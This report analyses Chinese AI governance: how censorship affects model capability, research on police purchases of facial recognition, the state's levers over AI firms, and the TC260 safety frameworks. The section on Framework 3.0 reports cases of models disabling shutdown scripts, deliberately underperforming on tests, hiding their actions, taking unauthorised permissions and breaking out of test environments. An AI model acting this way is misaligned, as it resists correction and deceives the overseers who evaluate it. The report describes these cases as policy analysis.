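Censorship could make models less useful. A developer that rejects a data source because slightly more than 5 percent of it is unacceptable also loses the rest. Training a model to avoid some questions might make it worse at answering others. In one small example, DeepSeek refused to give Pan and Xu travel advice about a section of the Great Wall, possibly because of nearby rock inscriptions praising Mao.

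Chinese models' benchmark results suggest that censorship does not do much general damage. On Raschka's measure, Kimi K3.1 Pro trailed the American models by only about three months in early December. Limited access to advanced chips alone could easily explain that gap.

Liu and colleagues have more direct evidence. They gave the Chinese models the same political requests but asked them only to classify each by how far it involved organising other people. Doubao refused some of this task. The other three models did all of it and correctly labelled criticism as non-mobilising 95 percent of the time. The models can evidently distinguish criticism from mobilisation, even though they often refuse both. This suggests that the developers changed the models' answers without doing much harm to their comprehension.

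Developers also can't avoid trouble by leaving politics out of the training data, because a model without any knowledge of party doctrine would lose marks on C-Eval. This Chinese benchmark of 13,948 multiple-choice questions includes Marxism and Mao Zedong Thought among its 52 subjects, according to Global Voices' *China is rushing to develop its AI-powered censorship system* (2025).

Censorship could still cause a small loss of capability. Coding and reasoning benchmarks would miss damage to a model's knowledge of modern Chinese history, and there is no uncensored version of Kimi for comparison. A developer could measure any loss by running the same benchmarks before and after political fine-tuning. So far, censorship seems to slow launches modestly and to have little visible effect on the models' capabilities.

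### How protests led to sales of facial recognition

Chinese police were buying AI long before ChatGPT. In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) studied police purchases of facial recognition to test whether an autocratic government and its AI industry can strengthen each other. They collected data on 9,267 news-reported episodes of unrest from 2014 to 2020, nearly three million government contracts, and the software that 7,837 facial-recognition firms had registered with the industry ministry.

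Police in prefectures, the level of government below provinces, bought more facial recognition technology after local unrest. When unrest rose by one standard deviation, purchases rose by about 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter. Purchases had barely increased before the unrest, so the police seem to have been reacting to it rather than preparing for it.

Something else, such as rapid local growth, might have caused both the unrest and the purchases, so Beraja and colleagues used the weather to test whether unrest was the cause. A thunderstorm can affect whether a protest happens, but it is not in itself an obvious reason for police to buy facial recognition months later. If purchases also rise after unrest that the weather helps to predict, the unrest is probably the cause. An algorithm selected the best predictors of unrest from 18 weather measures, combinations of them, and whether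 there was unrest elsewhere in China on the same day.

This method gave a larger effect, 0.35 to 0.38 standard deviations. That figure is somewhat fragile, though the direction of the effect is much more certain. The method divides the data at random, and the median estimate across 100 divisions was 0.24. Weather alone also predicted unrest poorly, and worked well only in combination with unrest elsewhere.

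To find out whether the technology reduced unrest, Beraja and colleagues could not just compare places with more and less of it, because the police buy most where they expect trouble. Instead, they asked whether weather that favours protest led to less unrest where the police already had more AI. Leaving out minor terms and controls, their estimate is:

unrest = 0.92 × weather − 0.23 × weather × AI stock

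Where the police have an average stock of AI, weather one standard deviation more favourable to protest raises unrest by 0.92 standard deviations. Where they have one standard deviation more AI, the same weather raises unrest by 0.69 standard deviations, a quarter less. AI bought by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools, had no clear effect of this kind. This makes it less likely that the difference arose simply because places with more police AI were better run.

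The firms benefited too. Beraja and colleagues followed firms that won their first police contract in a prefecture where unrest had recently been above the median. Over the next two years, these firms produced about ten more software products than they otherwise would have, an increase of 49 percent. About five of the ten were for commercial customers. The firms had not been growing unusually fast before they won the contracts.

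Any government contract might help a firm by giving it money and connections, so Beraja and colleagues compared police contracts with contracts from other public bodies in the same restless places. The police contracts still led to almost ten additional products. Controlling for the size of the firm and the contract reduced the estimate to about four, which was not statistically significant. The researchers consider this control too strict, because a contract's value is one of the ways it helps a firm. When they used the weather to identify restless places, the estimate was again about four but statistically significant. An effect of between four and ten products seems reasonable.

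Data seems to be a large part of the explanation. An earlier study, *Data-intensive Innovation and the State* (Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman, 2022), compared police contracts from prefectures with many surveillance cameras per person to contracts from prefectures with few. The contracts from prefectures with many cameras led to about two more commercial products over three years. One contract, from a city in Heilongjiang, required a system that could store and analyse at least 30 million facial images.

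A firm that uses police data to train an algorithm for tracking suspects can then adapt the algorithm to track customers for a shop. Police work also takes up engineers' time, so it might have crowded out commercial work, but on average the gain from the data was larger than this loss.

*AI-tocracy* describes most of the new products as small advances and does not attribute Chinese AI progress mainly to repression. The study could not determine whether the boom in facial recognition drew people and money away from other kinds of AI. If the boom did, the police may have sped up one technology and slowed others, possibly including language models.

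### From faces to text

For language models, the data advantage mostly disappears. Surveillance video is ideal for training a model to recognise faces, but not to write code or prove theorems. The text needed for those skills is largely public, and much of it is in English. The state holds some useful records, such as court files, but these would mainly help with specialised products. If police data was a major reason for facial-recognition firms' success, language-model firms have much less to gain from police contracts.

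DeepSeek and Moonshot also have different customers from the facial-recognition firms, whose buyers included the police. They have users around the world, including programmers who will switch to another model if it writes better code. Megvii and Yitu, two prominent facial-recognition firms in the studies, are not among today's leading developers of language models, so success in selling to the police evidently did not guarantee success with language models.

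The security services still want language models. Ryan and colleagues describe how the police, courts and prisons use them, with the speech-technology company iFlyTek as a major supplier. Chinese officials are also developing models that can monitor public opinion in Uyghur, Tibetan, Mongolian and Korean. DeepSeek and most other commercial models are not good enough in these languages, and there are too few customers to justify improving them, so the state is paying for it. Here political control is clearly producing AI that the market would not.

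But it does not bring China much closer to the frontier. A model that flags suspicious posts in Tibetan needs data in Tibetan far more than it needs advanced reasoning. The same goes for language models that firms train to censor. Global Voices expects these to catch more than keyword lists and manual review can, but a fairly small model can probably do this kind of sorting. Surveillance contracts may give some firms a steady income that helps to pay for research. But without an equivalent of the police video, these contracts probably do little to push firms towards more capable general models. Researchers could test this by repeating *AI-tocracy* with language-model firms, using benchmark scores in place of software registrations.

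### What firms learn to treat as safety

Chinese has one word, *anquan*, for both safety and security, and the content rules give it a strongly political meaning. In *Cybersecurity Technology—Safety Specifications for Generative Artificial Intelligence Pre-Training*, a draft standard for training data that CSET translated into English, the term covers physical safety and the prevention of disinformation, but also the censorship of criticism of party rule. A company doing serious work on *anquan* may be concerned mainly with censorship, because a politically unacceptable answer can delay its launch.

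Chinese developers get a lot of practice at controlling what their models say, and some of the resulting skills are useful against other dangers. A program that detects requests for help organising a march works much like one that detects requests for help making a nerve agent, and a company that already monitors every prompt could look for both.

Training a model to steer its answers may be worse. A developer that wants to find a model's faults needs it to report accurately on its knowledge and actions. Political fine-tuning rewards the model for fluent answers that omit or contradict the facts, sometimes on subjects it could have described correctly. It is unclear whether this also makes a model less truthful about subjects other than politics, and China's content tests give developers little reason to find out.

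## State power over companies, owners and staff

Chinese officials can put pressure on an AI company without using any AI rule. They can sit on its board, question its managers, keep its engineers in the country or cancel its sale. These powers could matter more than filing for restraining a dangerous model, because officials can use them long before a company applies to launch anything.

| Lever | Who holds it | How fast it works | Whether a firm can contest it |
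|---|---|---|---|
| Party committee | Party members on the staff, who answer to the local party organisation | Slowly, through routine contact | The firm has to allow one, though its own managers often run it |
| Golden share | A state fund or state-owned company | Months to arrange, then a veto whenever the board votes | Mostly before the sale, over the terms |
| Summons | Any regulator, and for AI usually the CAC | Days | No formal procedure |
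| Investigation | The CAC, the market regulator or the financial regulators | Interim limits within days, penalties after months | In court on paper, but the largest firms have accepted their penalties |
| Travel limit | Government agencies and the border police | Immediately | No known appeal for AI staff |
| Review of deals | The NDRC and MOFCOM | Months | In talks with officials, but a security ruling on foreign investment is final |

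### Party committees and golden shares

The party's constitution calls for a party organisation in any workplace with at least three party members, and company law requires firms to let it operate. In a state-owned company, the organisation discusses major decisions before the managers take them. In a private company, it has the smaller formal role of promoting party policy and checking that the company obeys the law. There seems to be no public case of a party organisation stopping or speeding up an AI model. Its main use to the authorities is probably as a source of information about the firm.

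A golden share gives the state more definite rights. Cheng and Lim (2025), in *Unpacking the State-Private Nexus in China's AI Development Path*, trace the idea to 2013, when the party proposed "special management shares" for state media companies that were taking on private money. The state later extended it to private internet firms. A state investor buys a small stake, often 1 percent, that carries a veto over matters such as investment direction and the choice of executives. A fund controlled by the CAC holds such stakes in subsidiaries of Alibaba and Tencent. In 2021 a state-backed company bought 1 percent of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary and appointed one of its three directors.

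The state's stakes seem meant to give the party authority over what people read and watch, since they are in companies that run news and video platforms. But a state-appointed director might also see things that the filing process misses. Training a large model is expensive, so it should appear in budgets that a board approves months before any launch. That depends on which subsidiary pays for the training. A state director at the company that operates a video app may never see the plans of the team that builds the models.

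### Ant and Didi

The state's best-known abrupt interventions came during the 2020–2022 crackdown. On 24 October 2020 Jack Ma, the founder of Alibaba and controlling shareholder of its payments affiliate Ant Group, gave a speech in Shanghai criticising financial regulators for holding back innovation. Four financial agencies summoned him and Ant's top executives on 2 November. The next day the Shanghai stock exchange suspended Ant's share sale, two days before trading was due to begin. The sale would have raised at least $34 billion, more than any before it.

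Ant's listing never went ahead. Regulators told it to reorganise as a financial holding company under the central bank's supervision. In April 2021 the market regulator fined Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan (about $2.8 billion) for abusing its market position, and Alibaba publicly accepted the fine. Ma gave up control of Ant in January 2023, and regulators fined Ant about 7 billion yuan that July.

Regulators did have a financial safety reason to act. Ant arranged a huge amount of consumer lending but kept only about 2 percent of it on its own books, so banks would have carried most of the losses if borrowers stopped paying. But this had been true for some time, and the same authorities had already approved the share sale. The timing suggests that the speech turned a regulatory problem into a question of party authority.

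Didi, the ride-hailing company, listed its shares in New York on 30 June 2021 and raised about $4.4 billion, reportedly after the CAC had urged it to wait. On 2 July the CAC opened a cybersecurity review and stopped Didi from signing up new users. Two days later it ordered app stores to remove the app. Didi left the New York exchange in June 2022, and the CAC fined it about 8 billion yuan ($1.2 billion) that July for violating data laws. Didi accepted the fine, and could not sign up new users again until January 2023.

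Officials took two days to impose the limit on Didi and about eighteen months to lift it. Their stated aim was to protect data, and they may have worried that American regulators could demand sensitive records from a company listed in New York. Didi probably made things worse by defying the CAC over the listing. The case shows that the CAC can stop a service's growth within days, without going to court. Didi's existing users could still book rides, however, and its engineers could keep working. A similar order against an AI company would reduce its income but would not by itself stop a training run or the company's own use of the model.

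### The summonses of September 2026

The CAC moved almost as fast against the AI labs this year. On 10 September Anthropic reported that seven Chinese companies had secretly passed customers' requests to its Claude models to collect the answers, which developers can use to train their own models, a practice called distillation. *China is investigating the AI labs Anthropic named* (Stan, 2026) reports that by 22 September the CAC had summoned all seven companies and questioned staff at DeepSeek and Moonshot. It had not decided on any penalty.

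The CAC's investigation is about data leaving China, much like the Didi investigation. The Information's *China Probes DeepSeek, Moonshot Over Potential Data Leaks to Anthropic* describes the concern as sensitive user data reaching an American company. If the CAC had been trying to stop distillation, it would presumably have started with Alibaba, which accounted for more than 151 million of the roughly 190 million exchanges that Anthropic counted. It concentrated instead on Moonshot, with about 23 million, and DeepSeek, with just over 12 million, because of examples in Anthropic's report.

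It could still slow the labs down by accident. A company that must stop sending its users' questions to Claude loses a cheap source of good training examples, which may make its next model weaker or delay it.

The CAC also seems to have learned of the problem from an American company's public report. Its own contacts with the labs, during and after filing, apparently hadn't revealed that some of them were sending millions of requests abroad. This suggests the CAC might also miss a dangerous training run, which produces far less outside traffic. Once it knew about the requests, it brought in seven of the country's most important AI companies in less than two weeks.

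### Keeping the engineers at home

China has long restricted foreign travel by academics, public employees and managers of state-owned companies. In 2026 it extended these limits to private AI firms. Bloomberg Law's *China Expands Travel Curbs to Top AI Talent at Private Firms* (2026) reported on 26 May that people doing advanced AI work at companies including Alibaba and DeepSeek now needed official approval to travel abroad. The rule covers founders and researchers as well as executives. Gulf News' *China imposes travel limits on AI workers at private firms* adds that agencies choose people for their strategic value, regardless of rank or employer.

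The limits have since been extended to families. According to a Bloomberg report of 28 September, summarised in InternetUA's *Побоюються витоку технологій. Влада Китаю обмежує виїзд із країни фахівцям* (2026), the spouses and children of certain AI and chip executives now also need permission to leave the country, even for short trips. Executives on business trips are much less likely to stay abroad if their families remain in China.

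A formal rule now adds to these quieter instructions. From 15 September, the authorities can ban people from leaving China if they merely suspect them of breaking export-control or technology-trade rules in ways that may threaten "industrial or technological security", according to *Beijing further tightens exit-and-entry rules* (2026). That phrase could cover a lot of ordinary work at an AI lab.

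The travel limits are clearly meant to keep technology at home, but their effect on the pace of Chinese AI is harder to judge. In the short run, an engineer who can't take a job in California probably keeps working in Hangzhou, which helps Chinese firms. Over several years, the limits might hurt them. heise online's *China expands travel restrictions for AI talent* warns that the limits could backfire, and Bloomberg's September report suggests that ambitious people may decide to leave early in their careers, before they are important enough to be put on a list. This is plausible, but nobody has shown it yet. It would be good evidence if, from 2026, a larger share of China's best AI graduates took their first job abroad.

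Travel controls also hurt safety. Researchers in different countries learn about each other's failures partly by meeting, but officials who approve trips have more reason to worry about a leaked secret than about a missed workshop on model testing.

### Undoing the sale of Manus

Manus is an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks such as browsing the web and writing reports. Its developer, Butterfly Effect, started in 2022 with offices in Beijing and Wuhan. The company launched Manus in March 2025 and raised $75 million in a round led by the American investor Benchmark. It then closed its Chinese offices, laid off staff there and moved to Singapore. China Money Network's *China Blocks Meta-Manus Deal Amid Tightened Investment Rules* (2026) notes that the move let the company get around American limits on investing in Chinese AI firms.

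Meta bought Manus on 29 December 2025 for more than $2 billion. The Chinese authorities opened an investigation soon afterwards, and the Financial Times reported that they had restricted the founders from leaving China. In April 2026 the NDRC ordered Meta to undo the purchase on national security grounds. Meta had said the deal "complied fully with applicable law" (*Manus splits from Meta after China orders reversal of $2bn deal*, 2026), but it carried out the order.

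Undoing the finished deal took time. Meta had cut its operational and data-sharing ties with Manus by 12 June, according to *Meta unwinds Manus AI deal after China order, signaling tighter global scrutiny* (Lee, 2026). The original investors were planning at the time to buy Manus back for about $2 billion, according to *Meta faces $2 billion buyback as China orders reversal* (Mullick, 2026). On 11 August Manus told its users that it was becoming independent again and would delete some of the data they had created since the sale. The separation came about seven and a half months after the purchase.

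Governments rarely reverse an American company's purchase of a company registered in Singapore, but China had leverage over both parties. The founders were Chinese citizens, apparently in China and unable to leave, and advertisers based in China brought in roughly a tenth of Meta's revenue in 2024. Both parties could expect little from an appeal, because China's Foreign Investment Law makes decisions from national security reviews of foreign investment final.

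The NDRC's order prevented an American company from acquiring Manus's team and know-how. It had little to do with the dangers of AI. Manus's product ran largely on models that other companies had trained, and nobody had to withdraw it or change how it worked. Users could keep using it under either owner.

### The June 2026 rules on overseas deals

The government soon gave this kind of control a firmer legal basis. The State Council, China's cabinet, published a regulation on outbound investment on 1 June that took effect on 1 July. Reed Smith's *China strengthens oversight of overseas investment with new regulations on outbound investment* (2026) dates the regulation's approval to 17 April, so officials were finishing the rules in the same month they blocked the Manus sale. The NDRC and MOFCOM jointly lead the security reviews, according to Haynes Boone's *China’s First Overarching Outbound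 Investment Regulation* (2026).

Earlier rules dealt mainly with Chinese companies buying shares in foreign ones. Morrison Foerster's *中国对外投资规则迎来新变化* (2026) identifies two changes that matter for AI firms. Limits on exporting technology now explicitly cover know-how transferred through people, for example when a company posts engineers abroad or trains staff across a border. Officials may also review a deal that takes place entirely outside China if it could affect national security, wherever the companies are registered. Together these changes cover most of what Butterfly Effect did. The law firm expects "offshore washing", in which a company with Chinese roots moves abroad to raise foreign money or sell itself, to become very hard to sustain.

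This power leaves a firm more room to argue than a summons does, because the firm can ask for approval and negotiate conditions. But it can be hard to know when to ask. Liu Tingting, a lawyer interviewed in *China's new investment rules impact overseas expansion* (Lim and Loo, 2026), expects companies in AI and robotics to seek approval whenever they are in doubt, which will slow their deals. Ellen Cheng, an entrepreneur in Singapore who works with Chinese AI founders, described them as largely unfazed, because they already knew about the constraints on moving talent and data.

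The state is extending the same control to funding. Lim and Loo cite a Bloomberg report from April that officials had told promising AI firms to turn down American capital in future funding rounds unless the government approved it. Keeping ownership at home could slow AI firms down, because training runs are expensive and a startup that loses access to American funds has to raise the same money from domestic investors, the Hong Kong stock market or the state.

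### Command or bargaining?

One reading of these cases is that firms obey the state because resisting would ruin them, and that the state rarely has to punish anyone because founders remember what happened to Jack Ma. If this reading is right, Beijing could stop a dangerous model with a phone call.

Cheng and Lim think command is too simple a description of the Chinese state's power over AI firms. They examined the state as an investor, a regulator and a buyer of AI, using company reports, policy documents, government contracts and a few interviews. They studied the 15 firms that the science ministry named as AI "national champions" between 2017 and 2019, including Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, Tencent and Huawei.

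The state owned very little of the 15 firms. In December 2024 its average stake was 6.17 percent, and it had no stake in ten of them. Without the surveillance-camera maker Hikvision, where the state held 41.6 percent, the average falls to about 3.6 percent. Small stakes can still carry influence. China Mobile, a state-owned telecom company, owned about 12 percent of the speech-technology firm iFlytek by 2021. Under their agreement, China Mobile nominates at least one member of the committee that advises iFlytek's board on strategy and research priorities.

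Cheng and Lim counted only shares in the parent company, or in the main operating company where there was no listed parent, so these figures miss golden shares in subsidiaries. They also write that the state holds equity in only three of the firms, but their table lists five. Their sample leaves out DeepSeek, Moonshot, Zhipu, MiniMax and ByteDance, which make up most of today's leading developers of language models.

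A more basic objection is that share ownership is a poor measure of state control. The state did not control Ant or Didi through shares when it blocked Ant's listing and had Didi's app removed from app stores. A large stake adds little to these regulatory powers, and without one the state avoids having to run the business.

The evidence on regulation is stronger. Local officials want AI companies in their cities, partly because growth and new technology help their careers, and they often apply rules gently to attract these companies. Wuhan let Baidu run fully driverless taxis commercially in 2022, although China had no national law on who would be liable for accidents. By 2024 Baidu had more than 400 there. Meituan, a delivery company, began commercial drone trials in Shenzhen in 2021 but got formal approval from the national aviation regulator only in 2023. Company founders also lobby directly.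 Pony Ma of Tencent submitted more than 50 proposals as a member of China's legislature.

This is real bargaining, and the softening of the generative-AI rules in 2023 looks like another example. But Beijing can take back what a city has allowed, and national regulators became stricter about self-driving cars after the Xiaomi crash.

The state appears less generous with data when it buys from AI firms than *AI-tocracy* and its companion study suggest. Cheng and Lim read a contract under which the facial-recognition firm Yitu supplied a railway police office. It required Yitu to hand over the source code it had written for the system, keep no copies, and return and delete all the data. A 2024 contract for cloud services in Sichuan bound Huawei to similar terms, with a penalty of 30 percent of the contract's value if it failed to return or destroy the data. Cheng and Lim conclude that firms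 produce more after winning such contracts because of government money and demanding specifications, more than because of police data.

Cheng and Lim have shown that some contracts forbid the reuse of data, but not that firms obey, and they acknowledge that there may be informal arrangements. Their explanation also doesn't easily account for an earlier finding that contracts from prefectures with more cameras led to more commercial products. Money and specifications alone wouldn't obviously produce that difference. Engineers may have learned from working with large amounts of video even if they deleted every file afterwards.

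Each account seems right about different situations. Firms bargain over subsidies, technical standards and how strictly a city enforces a rule, and they often get what they want. Once a central agency treats something as a matter of national security, they comply. If a large Chinese company had openly refused such an order and kept its business, that would be evidence against the command account, but there is no well-known case of this. The bargaining account better explains what happens before an order comes. For example, a city that has spent years attracting an AI lab has little reason to look for faults in its models or to tell Beijing about them.

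### What abrupt power costs

Abrupt interventions hurt the government too. Between October 2020 and October 2022 Alibaba's shares in New York lost about four-fifths of their value, and venture investment in China dropped sharply in 2022. The crackdown was only one cause, alongside Covid lockdowns, a property slump, rising interest rates and American threats to remove Chinese companies from US exchanges. Still, the suspension of Ant's share sale showed investors that a regulator could wipe out most of their expected profit two days before they received it. People who fear this will ask for a higher return before they invest, or put their money elsewhere.

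Beijing then tried to win back private companies. On 17 February 2025 Xi Jinping held a televised symposium with their heads, including Jack Ma, who sat in the front row, and DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng. The Private Economy Promotion Law, which took effect on 20 May 2025, promises private firms equal treatment and forbids officials from using administrative or criminal powers to interfere unlawfully in business disputes. It also affirms the party's leadership and leaves the financial, data and security laws in place, so it would probably not have protected Ant or Didi.

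Reassurance of this kind makes the next crackdown more damaging. A government that surprises investors once can say that it has changed, but if it does the same thing after a symposium and a new law, investors will trust its next promise much less. This gives Beijing a reason to hesitate before stopping a leading AI company, even if it has the legal power and suspects a problem.

The measures of 2026 complicate this argument because they make it harder for companies to leave. An engineer who needs permission to travel and a startup that can't take American money have few alternatives to obeying a harsh order. The travel and investment limits may therefore have made it easier for the state to command firms already in China. The main drawback is that future founders may start their companies elsewhere. So far there is little sign that many are doing so, and the founders Ellen Cheng works with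 evidently want to sell to the world while staying within China's rules.

How much an emergency halt would frighten investors also depends on whether they could tell that safety was the reason. Chinese aviation regulators can ground a type of aircraft after a crash without scaring off every airline investor, because the reason is obvious and the rules for flying again are public. If officials suddenly stopped a lab's training run, investors might not know whether the model was dangerous or the founder had offended someone in power. They could tell only if China had published what it counts as a dangerous model and what a company must do to resume work.

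## Chinese rules on loss of control and other catastrophic risks

The state has plenty of power over Chinese AI firms, but so far officials have used it mainly to control political speech, data and foreign deals. Officials have also written a good deal about AI escaping human control, and Xi Jinping raised that danger in a public speech in July 2026, but hardly any of these statements oblige developers to act.

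### Three versions of one framework

The fullest official treatment of these risks is the AI Safety Governance Framework, a catalogue of risks with suggested countermeasures. TC260 has published a version every September since 2024, under the CAC's guidance. *AI Safety Governance Framework Version 1.0* (2024) states in its introduction that it aims to promote consensus among governments, companies, researchers and others.

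Even that version included a loss-of-control scenario. According to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), TC260 would not rule out that a future AI might acquire outside resources, copy itself, become self-aware and seek power, and so compete with humans for control. Version 2.0 added a sudden leap in intelligence to this scenario and introduced a principle of "trusted application, preventing loss of control". It also introduced principles for grading risks, according to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* (2025). In *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, Sheehan and Singer (2025) saw growing concern in version 2.0 about loss of control and the abuse of open-source models. Wang Yingchun of the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a research institute, said on the CAC's website that the goal had changed from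 preventing risks to keeping the technology under human control. China Daily (2025) quotes him calling this change a "major leap".

Version 3.0 of the AI Safety Governance Framework came out on 14 September 2026. Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) lists the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies and one of the CAC's technical centres among the drafters, alongside research institutes and companies.

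TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) treats as current much that used to be hypothetical. It still lists escape from human control as a possible long-term consequence of AI, but it also includes milder forms among the ordinary flaws of today's models, alongside hallucination. It warns that a model may take system permissions and outside resources without authorisation to finish a task, and that it may deceive its evaluators, hide its real abilities or refuse instructions. A boxed passage describes cases from industry reports in which models rewrote or disabled a shutdown script to keep working. Other models noticed that they were being tested and deliberately did worse, or covered up what they had done. Some broke out of their isolated test environment into real outside systems to get a better score.

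In the preface, TC260 also describes AI as already showing signs of accelerating its own progress. It calls only for vigilance about whether the speed and direction of that progress will exceed what people can foresee and control. This passage bears most directly on the time available for correction, because a model that helps build its successor shortens the period in which anyone can find its faults.

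The passages on hacking and agents are more concrete. TC260 expects that people with little skill will launch complex attacks by typing ordinary sentences. It also warns that an agent given a legitimate task may decide by itself to attack a computer system while carrying it out. The longest of the three appendices is about managing the risks of agents. The News International's *Does China agrees with US AI safety fears?* (2026) reports that Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation, sees more common ground with American warnings than people assume.

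However, TC260's idea of safety is very broad. It lists, under the same heading of inherent risks, both models that deceive their evaluators and foreign governments that use export controls to cut off China's supply of chips and software.

### Innovation as the first priority

In a single sentence, TC260 says that development and security deserve equal weight, that promoting innovation is the "first priority", and that preventing risks is both the starting point and the goal. An official could cite part of it to justify almost any decision. But an official who wanted to halt a training run would be acting against the only aim TC260 ranks first, and would have to rely on a later clause about acting promptly against risks to national security or human survival.

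The principles also encourage "sandboxes", in which regulators let companies try out new technology under supervision, with room to make mistakes and correct them. A sandbox could give developers months to find a model's faults while it has few users. Regulators could also overlook those faults, since the principles' Chinese wording covers tolerating errors as well as correcting them.

The framework has separate safety guidance for developers of models and algorithms, which takes up about two of the Chinese text's 48 pages. TC260 wants to divide responsibility among developers, service providers and users, and to match safety measures to a risk grade. The grade depends on how intelligent a system is, the setting in which people use it and how widely they use it. A very capable model that a company uses only internally has a narrow setting and few users, so the last two factors could give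 it a lower grade than it deserves.

### Biological and chemical weapons

Officials are vaguer about weapons than about loss of control. On 1 September, two weeks before version 3.0 came out, Wang Lihong of the CAC's cybersecurity bureau listed five kinds of AI risk at a press conference. 孙 (2026) reports in *中央网信办：当前人工智能领域主要面临5方面安全风险挑战* that Wang said people should be highly alert to extreme loss of control, and cited recent cases of AI agents breaking out of tests and attacking real systems. Wang's comment on biology was closer to a warning about reckless scientists than about terrorists. Wang said only that AI makes it easier to enter ethically sensitive fields such as genetics, which could lead to research that crosses ethical lines.

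On 15 September, a reporter asked the foreign ministry how China assesses the risk that people will use AI to make biological weapons. According to Yicai, the spokesman Guo Jiakun talked about balancing development with security and mentioned the new framework, but gave no assessment. China's arms control white paper did raise the combination of AI and dual-use chemicals, which have both civilian and military uses. It left out other AI-enabled weapons and cyber misuse, according to AI Safety in China, Concordia AI's newsletter.

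Officials may have reasons not to discuss weapons in public, so this vagueness is only weak evidence that they are unconcerned. Chinese scientists are aware of the risk. Tsinghua professor Zhang Yaqin said in a lecture published in March 2026 that the threat of AI misuse for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons had risen from low to medium, according to AI Safety in China.

### Which rules bind a developer

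| Document | Date | What it covers | Duty on developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interim Measures and filing | August 2023 | Mostly content, with no test for catastrophic risk | Yes, before a public launch |
| Safety frameworks 1.0 to 3.0 | 2024–2026 | Loss of control and many other risks | None |
| TC260's emergency-response guidelines | September 2025 | Classifying, grading and responding to AI incidents | None |
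| Amended Cybersecurity Law | January 2026 | AI development and safety in general terms | No new ones |
| Joint guidelines on agents | May 2026 | Improper behaviour by agents | Some, but no known penalties |
| Comprehensive AI law | Not enacted | – | – |

The framework could still gain some force. Wen Yuheng, a law professor in Beijing, says in China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026) that version 3.0 is a non-mandatory benchmark that regulators may follow. The content standard is also formally only a recommendation, but the filing requirement gives it force. For the warnings about loss of control to gain similar force, TC260 would have to turn them into pass-or-fail criteria, and the CAC would have to check whether companies meet them.

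TC260 has been slow to do this. In January 2025 it published a list of planned standards for carrying out version 1.0. By April 2026, seven months after version 2.0, it had not updated the list.

The Cybersecurity Law is the only statute in the table, and its new AI clause mainly signals the government's interest. AI Safety in China found that the clause creates no new obligations for developers and does not directly address specific dangers such as AI-assisted cyberattacks. The emergency guidelines give companies and officials a common way to rate an incident, but they were not written for frontier models. Leia Wang of the Carnegie Endowment doubts that either the Chinese or the American government is ready for a real loss-of-control incident, according to The News International.

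Regulators have moved much faster on agents after a scare over OpenClaw, an agent that can run commands and open files on its user's computer. OpenClaw spread rapidly in China in early 2026, and the industry ministry issued a warning through its vulnerability database on 5 February. The national cybersecurity emergency team warned in mid-March about malicious plugins and hidden instructions on web pages. A week later the Ministry of State Security published a "Safe Lobster Farming Manual" for OpenClaw users, and TC260 drafted a guide to installing, running and removing the program.

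Under the joint guidelines on agents issued in May, developers must get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour by their agents, and users should keep the final say over an agent's decisions, according to The Straits Times. The guidelines name "operational loss of control" as a risk, a term that could cover anything from an agent that deletes the wrong files to one that resists shutdown. TC260 has also published a 90-page study of agent safety. AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* describes it as mostly about near-term problems such as data leaks and unauthorised use of tools, though it includes ways to limit an agent's autonomy and to intervene.

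These measures show that Chinese agencies can respond to a new AI danger within weeks if it resembles the cybersecurity problems they already handle. It also helped that OpenClaw was running on many computers, so anyone could see its failures, which would not be true of a model inside a lab.

A comprehensive AI law could fill some of the gaps. In July 2026 the NDRC promised to speed up the legislation, according to the law firm Merits & Tree's *人工智能月刊* (2026). A month later a foreign ministry official, Sun Xiaobo, told a United Nations meeting that China was accelerating its research into broader AI legislation, which sounds like an earlier stage.

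Two groups of legal scholars have been working on drafts for years, and both drafts now cover extreme risks. Scholars at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences want developers of foundation models to monitor and assess risks throughout a model's life, and to take technical measures against catastrophes from loss of control or from one failure setting off others. They extend these duties to agents. Monitoring throughout a model's life would presumably include training, which the filing rules don't cover. A group around the China University of Political Science and Law wants technical safety standards for frontier models, as well as early warning and accountability for extreme risks. The government hasn't adopted either draft, however, and the softening of the generative-AI rules in 2023 suggests that companies would lobby against the strictest parts.

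For now, the CAC's enforcement is about content. In the first phase of a campaign against AI misuse, the CAC dealt with more than 14,000 AI products and removed over six million pieces of illegal information, according to Merits & Tree's July bulletin. No comparable figure exists for enforcement against dangerous capabilities.

### What Xi Jinping meant

In January 2026, Xi warned about things spiralling out of control at a study session of the Politburo, the party's top leadership body, but he was speaking about future technologies in general. On 17 July, he opened the World AI Conference in Shanghai with a call for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response, so that AI would stay "always under human control", according to an English summary by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *President Xi Jinping Attends the Opening Ceremony of the 2026 World AI* (2026). He used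 the same language at the White House on 24 September, The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) reported.

Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies points out that Xi used the Chinese term for "loss of control", *shikong*, although the ministry's English summary does not contain those words. In DigiChina's *Forum*, a collection of specialists' reactions to the speech, she calls this his first known mention of loss of control as a risk specific to AI. She does not think it settles what he is worried about. His distinction between "inherent" and "secondary" risks might mean he is thinking about flaws in the models themselves. But an essay in the party's leading theory journal the day before had treated human control much more broadly, as preserving people's judgement and power.

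Based on the speech, Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China expects tighter regulation, most likely more testing of models' capabilities before release and stricter limits on what companies may release. Xiaomeng Lu of the Eurasia Group thinks Beijing treated model safety as a distant problem while Chinese models lagged, and takes it more seriously now that they are approaching the frontier. She leaves open whether the change is strategic or opportunistic, since a country that wants to lead global AI governance has to engage with other countries' fears.

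Lu's explanation resembles Singer and Sheehan's cycle, in which leaders tighten control when they feel technologically strong. If Lu is right, a Chinese lab that fell behind would face less scrutiny just when it had the most reason to cut corners on safety.

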